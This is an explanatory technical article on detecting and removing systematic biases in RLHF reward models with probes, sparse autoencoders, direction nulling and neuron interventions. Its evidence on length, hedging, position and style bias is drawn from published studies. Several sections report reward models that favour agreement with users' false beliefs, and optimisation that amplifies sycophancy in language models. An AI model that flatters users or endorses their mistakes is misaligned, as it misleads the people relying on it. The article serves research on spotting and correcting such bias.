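# Scanning reward models for systematic bias with interpretability tools

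## Reward models, their biases, and what it means to scan for them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, so that the score predicts which of two answers people (or an AI system standing in for them) would pick. They then use the score to train a second network, the language model that users talk to. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is now one of several stages in building a chat system, along with imitation of example answers and training on tasks whose results a program can check.

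A reward model's score is only a proxy for human judgement, and training will raise it in any way that works. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to long answers, or to answers that agree with the user, the language model that learns from it drifts towards writing longer answers and agreeing more. Developers often notice this late, in the finished product. Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output, to look for the unwanted preference in the reward model itself, before any language model has learned from it.

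### How a reward model learns to score

Training starts from a large set of prompts, each with two responses and a label saying which response the judge chose. One human comparison costs a dollar or more, by Lambert's estimate, and one from an AI judge less than a cent, so AI systems now supply many of the labels. The usual assumption about these labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

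$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the judge picks A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

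The loss is 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points, 0.69 when the two tie, and 3.05 when the rejected answer leads by 3. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, so only differences between scores for the same prompt have meaning. The loss also has no term for truth or usefulness. Any attribute that helps predict the label will lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to quality.

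The network itself is usually a language model with its last part swapped out. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer by layer, a vector of numbers for each token. Such a vector is a hidden state. An ordinary language model turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model instead has a reward head, a single linear layer that turns the hidden state of the very last token into the score:

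$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a learned vector of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The standard recipe discards the head's outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out, so the last hidden state must contain everything about the answer that affects the score. In the two 8-billion-parameter reward models that Nadaf (2026) analyzed in *reward-lens*, that state is the output of a stack of 32 layers. In one of them, Skywork-Reward, it consists of 4,096 numbers.

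The difference between two answers' scores is $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, because $b$ cancels. However complicated the computation that produces the two hidden states, it affects the comparison only through this projection onto $w$. Nadaf therefore treats $w$ as the natural axis for every question about a reward model's internals. Ordinary language models have no such fixed axis, because they output a distribution over tens of thousands of possible tokens.

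### Where the scores go, and how small preferences grow

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the user sees the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to help with automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. A flaw in one reward model can therefore affect a product through several of these uses.

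All of these uses magnify small preferences, and for reinforcement learning the size of the effect has a neat formula. Developers normally maximise the average score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by an exponential of the score:

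$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. If answers with some verbal habit score $\delta$ points more than otherwise equal answers without it, the odds of seeing the habit rise by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\delta$ is twice $\beta$, a habit that appeared in 5% of answers appears in 28%. Best-of-N selection can amplify the habit even more. If 16 sampled answers would otherwise tie, even a tiny bonus breaks the tie, and the same 5% habit appears in 56% of selected answers.

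Real answers never tie so tidily, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have the attribute, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without it. The share changes by exactly

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Optimisation cannot change how often an attribute appears if the starting model never or always shows it, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero. Otherwise, when optimisation is weak, the difference in average score determines whether the attribute becomes more or less common. When optimisation is strong, the exponentials give great weight to the highest scores, so a few answers with extremely high scores can make an attribute more common even if answers with it score lower on average.

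Shapira and colleagues then measured that difference for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30-40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Under best-of-N selection, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose with N on those prompts but fell on the rest. The candidate answers were somewhat artificial, because they came from explicit instructions to agree or to correct. But the researchers measured the score gap on answers from one model and tested selection on answers from another, so the gap seems to be a usable warning that optimisation will increase sycophancy.

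Similar cases have occurred in production. In 2020, the people comparing summaries for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* tended to prefer longer ones, and the trained models converged on the longest summary allowed. Length accounted for a minority of the improvement, as controlling for it cut the rate at which people preferred the largest model's summaries from 70% to 65%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", yet during training the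 habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Some of those outputs then entered the training data for later models. The bias was unintended, and nobody would have put it on a list of things to check.

### What counts as a systematic bias

A model might answer the question "What is 17 times 6?" with "The answer is 112" or with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 112." Both responses are wrong (the product is 102), and they differ only in the hedge. Two responses built to differ in one attribute form a contrast pair. A reward model might score the blunt version 1.3 and the hedged version 0.4, with similar gaps across hundreds of such questions. Whether this is a bias depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

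One claim is that the network represents hedging, meaning that its hidden states after hedged answers differ consistently from those after blunt ones. This is nearly always true of anything a language model can read, and it isn't a defect, because a reward model has to detect hedging to judge it sensibly.

A further claim is that the score depends on hedging, meaning that adding or removing a hedge changes the score when the rest of the text stays the same. A model can represent hedging without this being true. If hedging shifts the final hidden state by a distance $c$ along a unit vector $p$, the score changes by $c\,(w \cdot p)$, which is zero when $p$ is perpendicular to $w$. A space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to $w$, so the hidden state can hold a lot of information that the head ignores. This calculation applies only to the hidden state that enters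 the head. A direction in an earlier layer can be perpendicular to $w$ and still affect the score, because later layers can transform it into a direction that is not perpendicular to $w$.

Measuring the network cannot establish the last claim, that the dependence is unwanted. Someone also has to specify what a good score would look like. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this for hedging. A reward model that is competent at the task should rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, both above any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. Bluntness raises the score in both of our cases, but by this standard that is a fault for the wrong answer "112" and acceptable for the correct answer "102".

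A systematic bias is a repeatable change in score caused by an attribute that the developers do not want rewarded or penalised when quality is held fixed. Longer answers often score higher in ordinary data, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of that correlation tracks real information, so the correlation alone does not show that a reward model is biased. Researchers therefore build contrast pairs from scratch, as in the arithmetic example, or make counterfactual rewrites, in which they edit an existing answer to add or remove one attribute and keep everything else as close as possible. Neither method holds quality perfectly fixed. A wordier solution to a math problem, for example, usually explains more as well, and a reader might reasonably value the explanation.

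### The usual suspects and where they come from

Most research so far has focused on a handful of attributes. The oldest is length: reward models have tended to favour longer answers, though some newer ones, trained on data curated to counter this, give lower scores to long correct answers. Formatting also matters, and *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that rank well-presented responses above ones with better content. A confident tone can raise the score whether or not the answer is right. Agreement with the user can outweigh accuracy, as in the sycophancy experiment above. When a prompt or response lists several options, the position of the correct one can also change the score. This effect was already known in language models, and Fein and colleagues found it in reward models too.

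Many such preferences enter through the labels. Shapira and colleagues give a precise condition for the case of agreement, under the idealised assumptions of unlimited data and labeller choices that follow the Bradley-Terry form. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairings. The learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. Counting majorities can give the wrong result, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If labellers lean towards agreement 60 to 40 in nine pairings out of ten, but choose the agreeing answer only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about -0.09, and the reward model will favour correction on average.

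Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise mostly averages out over a large dataset, but an AI judge's consistent quirks remain, and the reward model can learn them.

### Probes, autoencoders and features

To look for an attribute inside the network, researchers need a way to read hidden states, whose individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a direction in the space of hidden states that separates examples with an attribute from examples without it. One common recipe takes the average hidden state over many hedged answers, subtracts the average over their blunt counterparts, and scales the result to length one:

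$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-} \rVert}$$

The projection $p \cdot h$ of a new hidden state then indicates how strongly the attribute is present. A probe takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples, so someone must think of the attribute first. A probe alone can show that the model represents the attribute, but not that the attribute affects the reward. Flaws in the examples also carry over to the probe. For example, if the hedged answers are also longer, the direction will mix hedging with length.

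Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They rest on the idea that a hidden state is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock, with a different few in play for each token. An SAE is a small network that learns such a stock, its dictionary, from a great many hidden states. For each hidden state it computes a list of activation strengths $f_i$, nearly all zero, and uses them to rebuild the original:

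$$\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, with a fixed direction $d_i$ and, for each token, an activation strength $f_i$; the vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training balances two aims in one loss:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each hidden state from few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Some versions, including the one in Nadaf's software library, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and names the feature, for example "apologies" or "numbered lists". The name is a guess about what the passages have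 in common and can be wrong. The reconstruction is also inexact, so the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct may also affect the score.

### Scanning inside and testing from outside

A scan for a named bias begins with a hypothesis. Researchers pick an attribute such as length, construct contrast pairs, find the matching direction or features in the hidden states, and check how much they contribute to the score. Fein and colleagues did this with probes on five reward models. Using an SAE does not make a scan open-ended. Sun and colleagues used SAE features, but they also chose the attribute in advance and used contrast pairs to find the features that respond to it.

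In an open-ended scan, researchers start without a particular bias in mind. They run a large and varied collection of answers through the reward model, rank its features by how strongly they are associated with high or low scores, and then work out what the top features represent. This could in principle reveal a bias that nobody suspected. Most of the work comes after the ranking, because the list of candidates is long and includes both coincidences and perfectly good reasons to score an answer highly.

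Neither kind of search requires access to the network's internals. The sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues compared only scores, as did OpenAI's audit of creature words, which users and employees had already noticed. Searches that don't start with a suspected bias can also rely on scores alone. For example, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations for the scores that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave to 50 pairs of responses, filters these explanations with counterfactual tests and merges those that remain into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

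Score tests have the large advantage of measuring dependence directly. If removing a hedge changes the score, the score depends on the hedge or on something else the edit disturbed. Internal evidence is less direct: Nadaf found that the components that appeared to contribute most to a score were not reliably the ones whose replacement changed it. Looking inside can still help because score tests only cover edits that a person or language model has thought of, while the hidden states may hold attributes that nobody has proposed. An internal direction also gives developers something specific to remove without retraining the whole model.

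### Which reward systems have a head to scan

Methods built around $w$ suit the standard reward model, which produces a single score. They can be adapted, with some loss, to models with several outputs. ArmoRM, one of the two models that Nadaf studied, scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single vector $w$. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 directions by default, but users can ask for them separately. Outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether a solution will end in the right answer, and process reward models, which grade each step of a chain of reasoning, also have learned heads. These heads produce many outputs per response, so anyone running a scan has to choose which outputs to explain.

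A language-model judge is an ordinary language model that is given two answers and some instructions and writes a verdict, so it has no scoring head. In early work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of producing preference labels from written principles, researchers could compare the probabilities that the judge assigned to the tokens "A" and "B". The difference between those tokens' output vectors would serve as a rough substitute for $w$. Judges now commonly write out their reasoning first, so the verdict depends on a long stretch of generated text and no single projection captures it. Their biases can still be passed on to models that can be scanned, because many scalar reward models train on labels that such judges produce.

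Rubric graders split the judgement into a checklist, such as whether a reply names exactly five artefacts and whether each comes from a different culture. A language model usually marks the items, and a formula combines the marks. If the formula is a weighted sum, anyone can read the weights without a probe, but the weights can still be biased. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such weights to preferences that the language model Gemma had expressed under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Because the researchers could see this, they could forbid a positive sign and fit the weights again. But bias in how a grader marks an individual item would not show up in the weights.

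Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model altogether. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy given earlier and solves it for the reward. If $\rho$ stands for the ideal policy's probability of an answer divided by the starting model's probability of the same answer, the result is:

$$r = \beta \log \rho + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can then train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using the log-ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's in place of a score. This implicit reward is a sum over every token of the response, computed from two networks, so it can't be obtained by applying a vector $w$ to a final hidden state. Anyone who has both networks can still compute it for each member of a contrast pair, so tests on scores also work for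 DPO without changes. Projections onto a reward head do not, although a DPO-trained model can learn the same bias toward length or agreement from the preference data.

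## Linear probes for a bias named in advance

A developer who suspects that a reward model penalizes hedged answers can collect a few hundred contrast pairs, find the direction in which hedging moves the final hidden state, and remove that direction before the reward head computes the score. Fein and colleagues applied this method to five reward models and several suspected biases. It worked well for hedging, fairly well for length, unevenly for position and poorly for agreement with the user. They concluded that some biases are simple enough to remove this way and others are not, but their data only partly support this distinction.

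### From contrast pairs to an edited reward head

For hedging, Fein and colleagues use contrast pairs like the two answers to "What is 17 times 6?" above. They record the final layer's hidden state at the last token, just before the reward head, and compute the probe direction $p$ from the difference between the two averages, using the earlier formula. For most datasets, they set aside about 500 questions to build the probe.

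They then subtract from every new hidden state some or all of its component along $p$, which they call nulling:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, and smaller values remove only part of it. Before nulling several directions at once, they make the directions perpendicular to one another to avoid subtracting any component twice.

Because the reward head is linear, the effect on the score takes one line to work out:

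$$r_{\text{null}} = w \cdot h_{\text{null}} + b = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The same terms, grouped differently, give

$$r_{\text{null}} = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h + b$$

Nulling at the final layer is equivalent to replacing the head's weight vector $w$ with a slightly different one. A developer can make this edit once and then run the reward model as before, with no extra computation.

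The correction is the product of $p \cdot h$, which measures how strongly an answer shows the attribute, and $w \cdot p$, which measures how much the head's score rises with the attribute. If the network represents an attribute but the score doesn't depend on it, $w \cdot p = 0$ and the correction is zero for every answer. At a reward model's last layer, computing this one dot product is enough to identify such cases, whereas earlier work on other language networks needed experiments to show that they exist. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property that the experimenters had assigned at random and that was irrelevant to the network's task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic properties from a language model's hidden states and concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean that later layers use the property.

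For detecting a bias, though, the probe adds nothing to a score test on the same pairs. If $d$ is the difference of means before scaling, the average score gap between hedged and blunt answers is $w \cdot d = \lVert d \rVert\,(w \cdot p)$, which developers can measure from the scores alone. The probe is useful because it gives them a direction to remove. By the same formula, nulling with $\alpha = 1$ makes the average gap on the probe's own pairs exactly zero for any attribute, so developers need new examples to test whether the correction works.

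All of this assumes that $p$ comes from the same vector that the head reads. Many networks rescale the last layer's output to a standard size before passing it on. If researchers record hidden states before this normalisation, nulling shortens the vector, the rescaling then enlarges what is left, and the simple formula for the change in score no longer holds.

A toy case with two-dimensional hidden states shows how the edit can succeed or fail. Suppose the first coordinate tracks correctness, the second tracks verbosity, and $w = (1, 0.4)$. The reward model then mostly rewards correctness but also slightly rewards verbosity. A clean verbosity probe is $p = (0, 1)$. A tilted probe, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, could arise if the verbose examples used to build it were also more often correct.

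| Answer | Hidden state | Original score | After nulling the clean probe | After nulling the tilted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 0.5) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, verbose | (1.5, 2) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| Correct, verbose | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| Wrong, concise | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The original model ranks the wrong verbose answer above the correct concise one. Nulling the clean probe changes the head to $(1, 0)$ and corrects the order. Nulling the tilted probe changes the head to roughly $(0.45, -0.34)$, which also corrects that pair but replaces the bias towards length with a bias against it, so the model now ranks a wrong concise answer above a correct verbose one.

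### Length, hedging, confidence and position

Four of the five reward models were recent and strong. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model from 2023, built on a network called DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each grade-school math problem in GSM8K 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The Llama model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often with and without the padding. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after nulling.

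| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa did not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but it scored padded solutions higher. After nulling removed that bias, its accuracy was close to chance in both columns. The newer models, trained on data curated against verbosity, had the opposite bias, and padding a correct solution often lowered its score below that of a wrong one. The same procedure corrects both biases because the sign of the correction follows the sign of $w \cdot p$, which differs between the models. Nulling closed about three quarters of the gap in the AllenAI model, but the two-point gain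 in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

Hedging had a larger and more uniform effect. On multiple-choice versions of the math problems, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to a blunt wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. Across models and datasets, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After nulling, the penalty was between -3.6 and 1.8 points. The algebra makes a result like this likely, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the probe questions.

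After nulling removed the average penalty on hedging, Skywork-Llama-8B's score still contained a signal about the model's own competence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the model had preferred the blunt version of the correct answer almost every time before nulling, whether or not it could itself pick that answer out from the alternatives. Afterwards, it preferred the blunt version in 65% of cases when it could pick out the correct answer and in 34% when it could not. The pattern did not hold everywhere. On the math questions that it got wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the blunt version 61% of the time.

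Nulling also has a drawback here. Fein and colleagues' standard is that a blunt correct answer should never rank below the same answer with a hedge. On the MMLU questions it got right, the edited Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged version higher in 35% of cases, up from 0.3% before the edit. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how much harm confident errors do compared with needless hedges.

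A related experiment added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favour higher-confidence labels on questions it gets right. The table shows the rank correlation between the favoured label and correctness at different nulling strengths.

| Reward model | No nulling | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
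|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | -0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full nulling doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based models. In those two, the preference for "high" already followed correctness fairly well, so removing the direction removed useful information along with the bias. The best result for Skywork-Llama-8B, a rise from 0.350 to 0.353, is within the margin of error. A developer therefore has to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model on labelled data, and some models will probably gain little.

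Of the biases assumed to be simple, position was the hardest to remove. When the correct option moved between A, B, C and D, DeBERTa's accuracy on the math questions varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which nulling reduced to 4.3. The newer models varied less, but nulling also helped them less. The smallest Skywork model's standard deviation fell from 17.2 to 16.0 on the same questions, and Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve on any of the four datasets. When the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa did best if the correct one came last, and the newer models tended to do best if it came first. In this format, nulling reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's position gap on math questions from 24.3 points to 19.1.

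### Side effects, and a test with best-of-N selection

Removing a bias could also damage the model's general judgement. Fein and colleagues checked this with RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores the best of several answers highest. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after they nulled the directions for length, position and hedging together. Their formal test established only that the loss was below 5 points, a lenient margin given that about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured losses were much smaller, and the largest among the strong models was the AllenAI model's drop from 79.8% to 77.9%.

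Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In one Skywork model, nulling the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2 but barely changed accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the effect of a score gap depends on its ratio to the penalty weight $\beta$. A developer who swaps in the edited model without adjusting $\beta$ would therefore get much weaker optimisation, and might mistake the resulting policy's milder behaviour for a successful correction.

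The length probe's results were also ambiguous outside math. In DeBERTa, nulling the probe's direction cut the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. The AllenAI model penalised padding in math solutions, but its scores on RewardBench 2 already rose with length, and nulling increased the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that nulling repaired an overcorrection, as intended. It could equally mean that a direction learned from padded math solutions is the wrong one for general conversation.

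For best-of-N selection on open-ended prompts, they built new length probes instead of reusing the math one. They sampled 64 answers to each of 293 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, they measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, and nulling reduced its average size from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge whose verdicts were statistically adjusted for length then compared the edited and original models' selections. The edited model's selections won between 51.5% and 54.4% of the time for four of the five reward models, but 46.2% for the AllenAI model. That loss is compatible with the warning in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can redirect optimisation towards another.

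On GSM8K, where correctness is easy to check, nulling raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, and no other model moved by more than 0.2 points. Nulling made selection less dependent on length, but for good reward models it hardly changed how often the selected answer was right.

The same experiments show that developers have to measure length bias among answers to the same prompt. A rival method fits a single length trend across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly to 0.12. The overall figure was misleading because best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt.

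### Agreement with the user, and familiar styles

To study sycophancy, Fein and colleagues first found the questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own. They then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. The AllenAI model, which is strong by other measures, switched 58% of the time. It also agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so its good record with correct users partly reflects a general tendency to agree.

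The probe for this bias contrasted answers that repeated the user's suggestion with answers that did not. Nulling it gave erratic results. On the math questions, the AllenAI model favored users' wrong suggestions more often after the edit (89%, up from 76%). On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, a correct hint now helped only 28% of the time, down from 96%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B favored wrong suggestions less often (16%, down from 37%), but correct hints also helped it less often (17%, down from 57%).

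The other stubborn case was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real user prompts and measured the probability each of ten language models assigned to each answer, relative to the median of the others. An answer with an unusually high probability under one model is roughly in that model's style. The correlations with reward were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and the three Skywork models gave lower scores to answers in the style of the older Llama 2 models.

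These correlations are useful, but they are weaker evidence of bias than the contrast pairs because they don't hold quality fixed. Qwen2.5-7B may assign higher probability to good answers than Llama 2 does, in which case a sound reward model would show the same pattern. Fein and colleagues argue that nulling one direction could not remove the preference because style is so entangled with content. This is plausible, but it rests on indirect evidence rather than a nulling experiment like the one for sycophancy.

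### Are some biases really more complex than others?

Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which a single direction (or a few, for position) captures well enough to remove. They classify sycophancy and style as high-complexity. They based this split mainly on whether nulling removed the bias, and looked for independent support using iterative nullspace projection. This technique trains a linear classifier to recognise an attribute from hidden states, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what remains. If the attribute occupies one direction, the second classifier should do no better than chance.

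They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The ranges cover the five reward models.

| Distinction to recognise | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Padded or concise | 0.84-1.00 | 0.51-0.77 |
| Hedged or blunt | 0.81-1.00 | 0.52-0.56 |
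| Position of the chosen option | 0.64-0.94 | 0.51-0.54 |
| Style | 0.66-0.85 | 0.53-0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a right user | 0.49-0.77 | 0.38-0.53 |

Hedging behaves exactly as a simple bias should, but the table's figures for the other biases do not match the classification. The figures for position and style overlap heavily, and in four of the five models the second style classifier scores about 0.54, close to chance. The highest figure in the last column, 0.77, is for length in the smallest Skywork model, even though length is classified as a simple bias.

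There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that this test measures complexity. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for erasing an attribute so that no linear classifier can recover it from the data used to fit the formula. For any yes-or-no attribute, however complex, the formula needs to remove only one direction, the difference in means. Nulling a difference-of-means probe gives the same guarantee, because it makes the two averages equal. The formula subtracts a different amount from each hidden state, because it accounts for correlations between coordinates to change the states as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods agree when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a second classifier still works after nulling, this shows that the first one's direction was not the difference in means, not that the attribute needs many directions.

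The sycophancy row poses a different problem because both classes consist of agreeing answers, and the classifier has to recognise whether the user was right. The low figures don't show whether agreement itself has a simple direction, but they suggest that agreeing with a falsehood looks much like agreeing with a truth at the final layer. That would explain why nulling the agreement direction fails, because editing $w$ changes the reward for both. To penalise only agreement with falsehoods, the reward head would need a direction that marks it, and these reward models appear to lack a clear one.

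This suggests that nulling is better reserved for attributes that the developers never want rewarded or penalised, such as padding or the position of an option. It does not suit attributes that are good in some contexts and bad in others, even if a single direction represents them perfectly. Confidence labels fall in between, which would explain why full nulling helped some models and hurt others.

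In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe to recognise sycophancy from the internal activations of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. As N rose towards 32, best-of-N selection made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less under the penalised reward.

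Any influence of the user's opinion is unwanted in this task, so a uniform penalty is appropriate. A penalty can also go further than nulling, which with $\alpha = 1$ removes exactly the head's weight on $p$. Applied to the final hidden state, a penalty would change the head to $w - \lambda p$, with $\lambda$ chosen by the developer. A large enough $\lambda$ would make the reward model lower its scores for any agreement with the user. The poem test would not detect the resulting harm, since it had no users whose opinions were correct.

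### Holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervened on individual neurons throughout the network rather than nulling at the final layer. They chose five attributes that a program can measure: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the overlap in wording between prompt and answer. Using 500 examples, they ranked every neuron by the correlation between its activation at the last token and each attribute. They then fixed the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median values whenever the reward model scored an answer.

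The idea comes from causal inference. An answer $x$ affects the score partly through the selected neurons $m(x)$ and partly by other routes. Fixing the neurons at the same values $m^*$ for both answers leaves only the other routes:

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

Statisticians call this the controlled direct effect. Here it isolates the effect of content only if the selected neurons encode the style attributes and little else, which a correlation with length doesn't guarantee.

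Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, so surface features seem to enter the computation early. The neurons selected for length were mainly in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the last token draws on. A final-layer probe could not have shown this.

As a correction, the method had very little effect. In the 2-billion-parameter reward model GRM, Shinoda and colleagues fixed 1.7% of the neurons, and accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. In a larger model, FsfairX, they fixed 0.085% of the neurons, and accuracy on the same part fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A crude length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part to 59.6% but lowered it by 6 points on the easy part, where the better answer is also the more polished one. The neuron method largely avoided such trade-offs,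 which is easier to do when the main effect is small.

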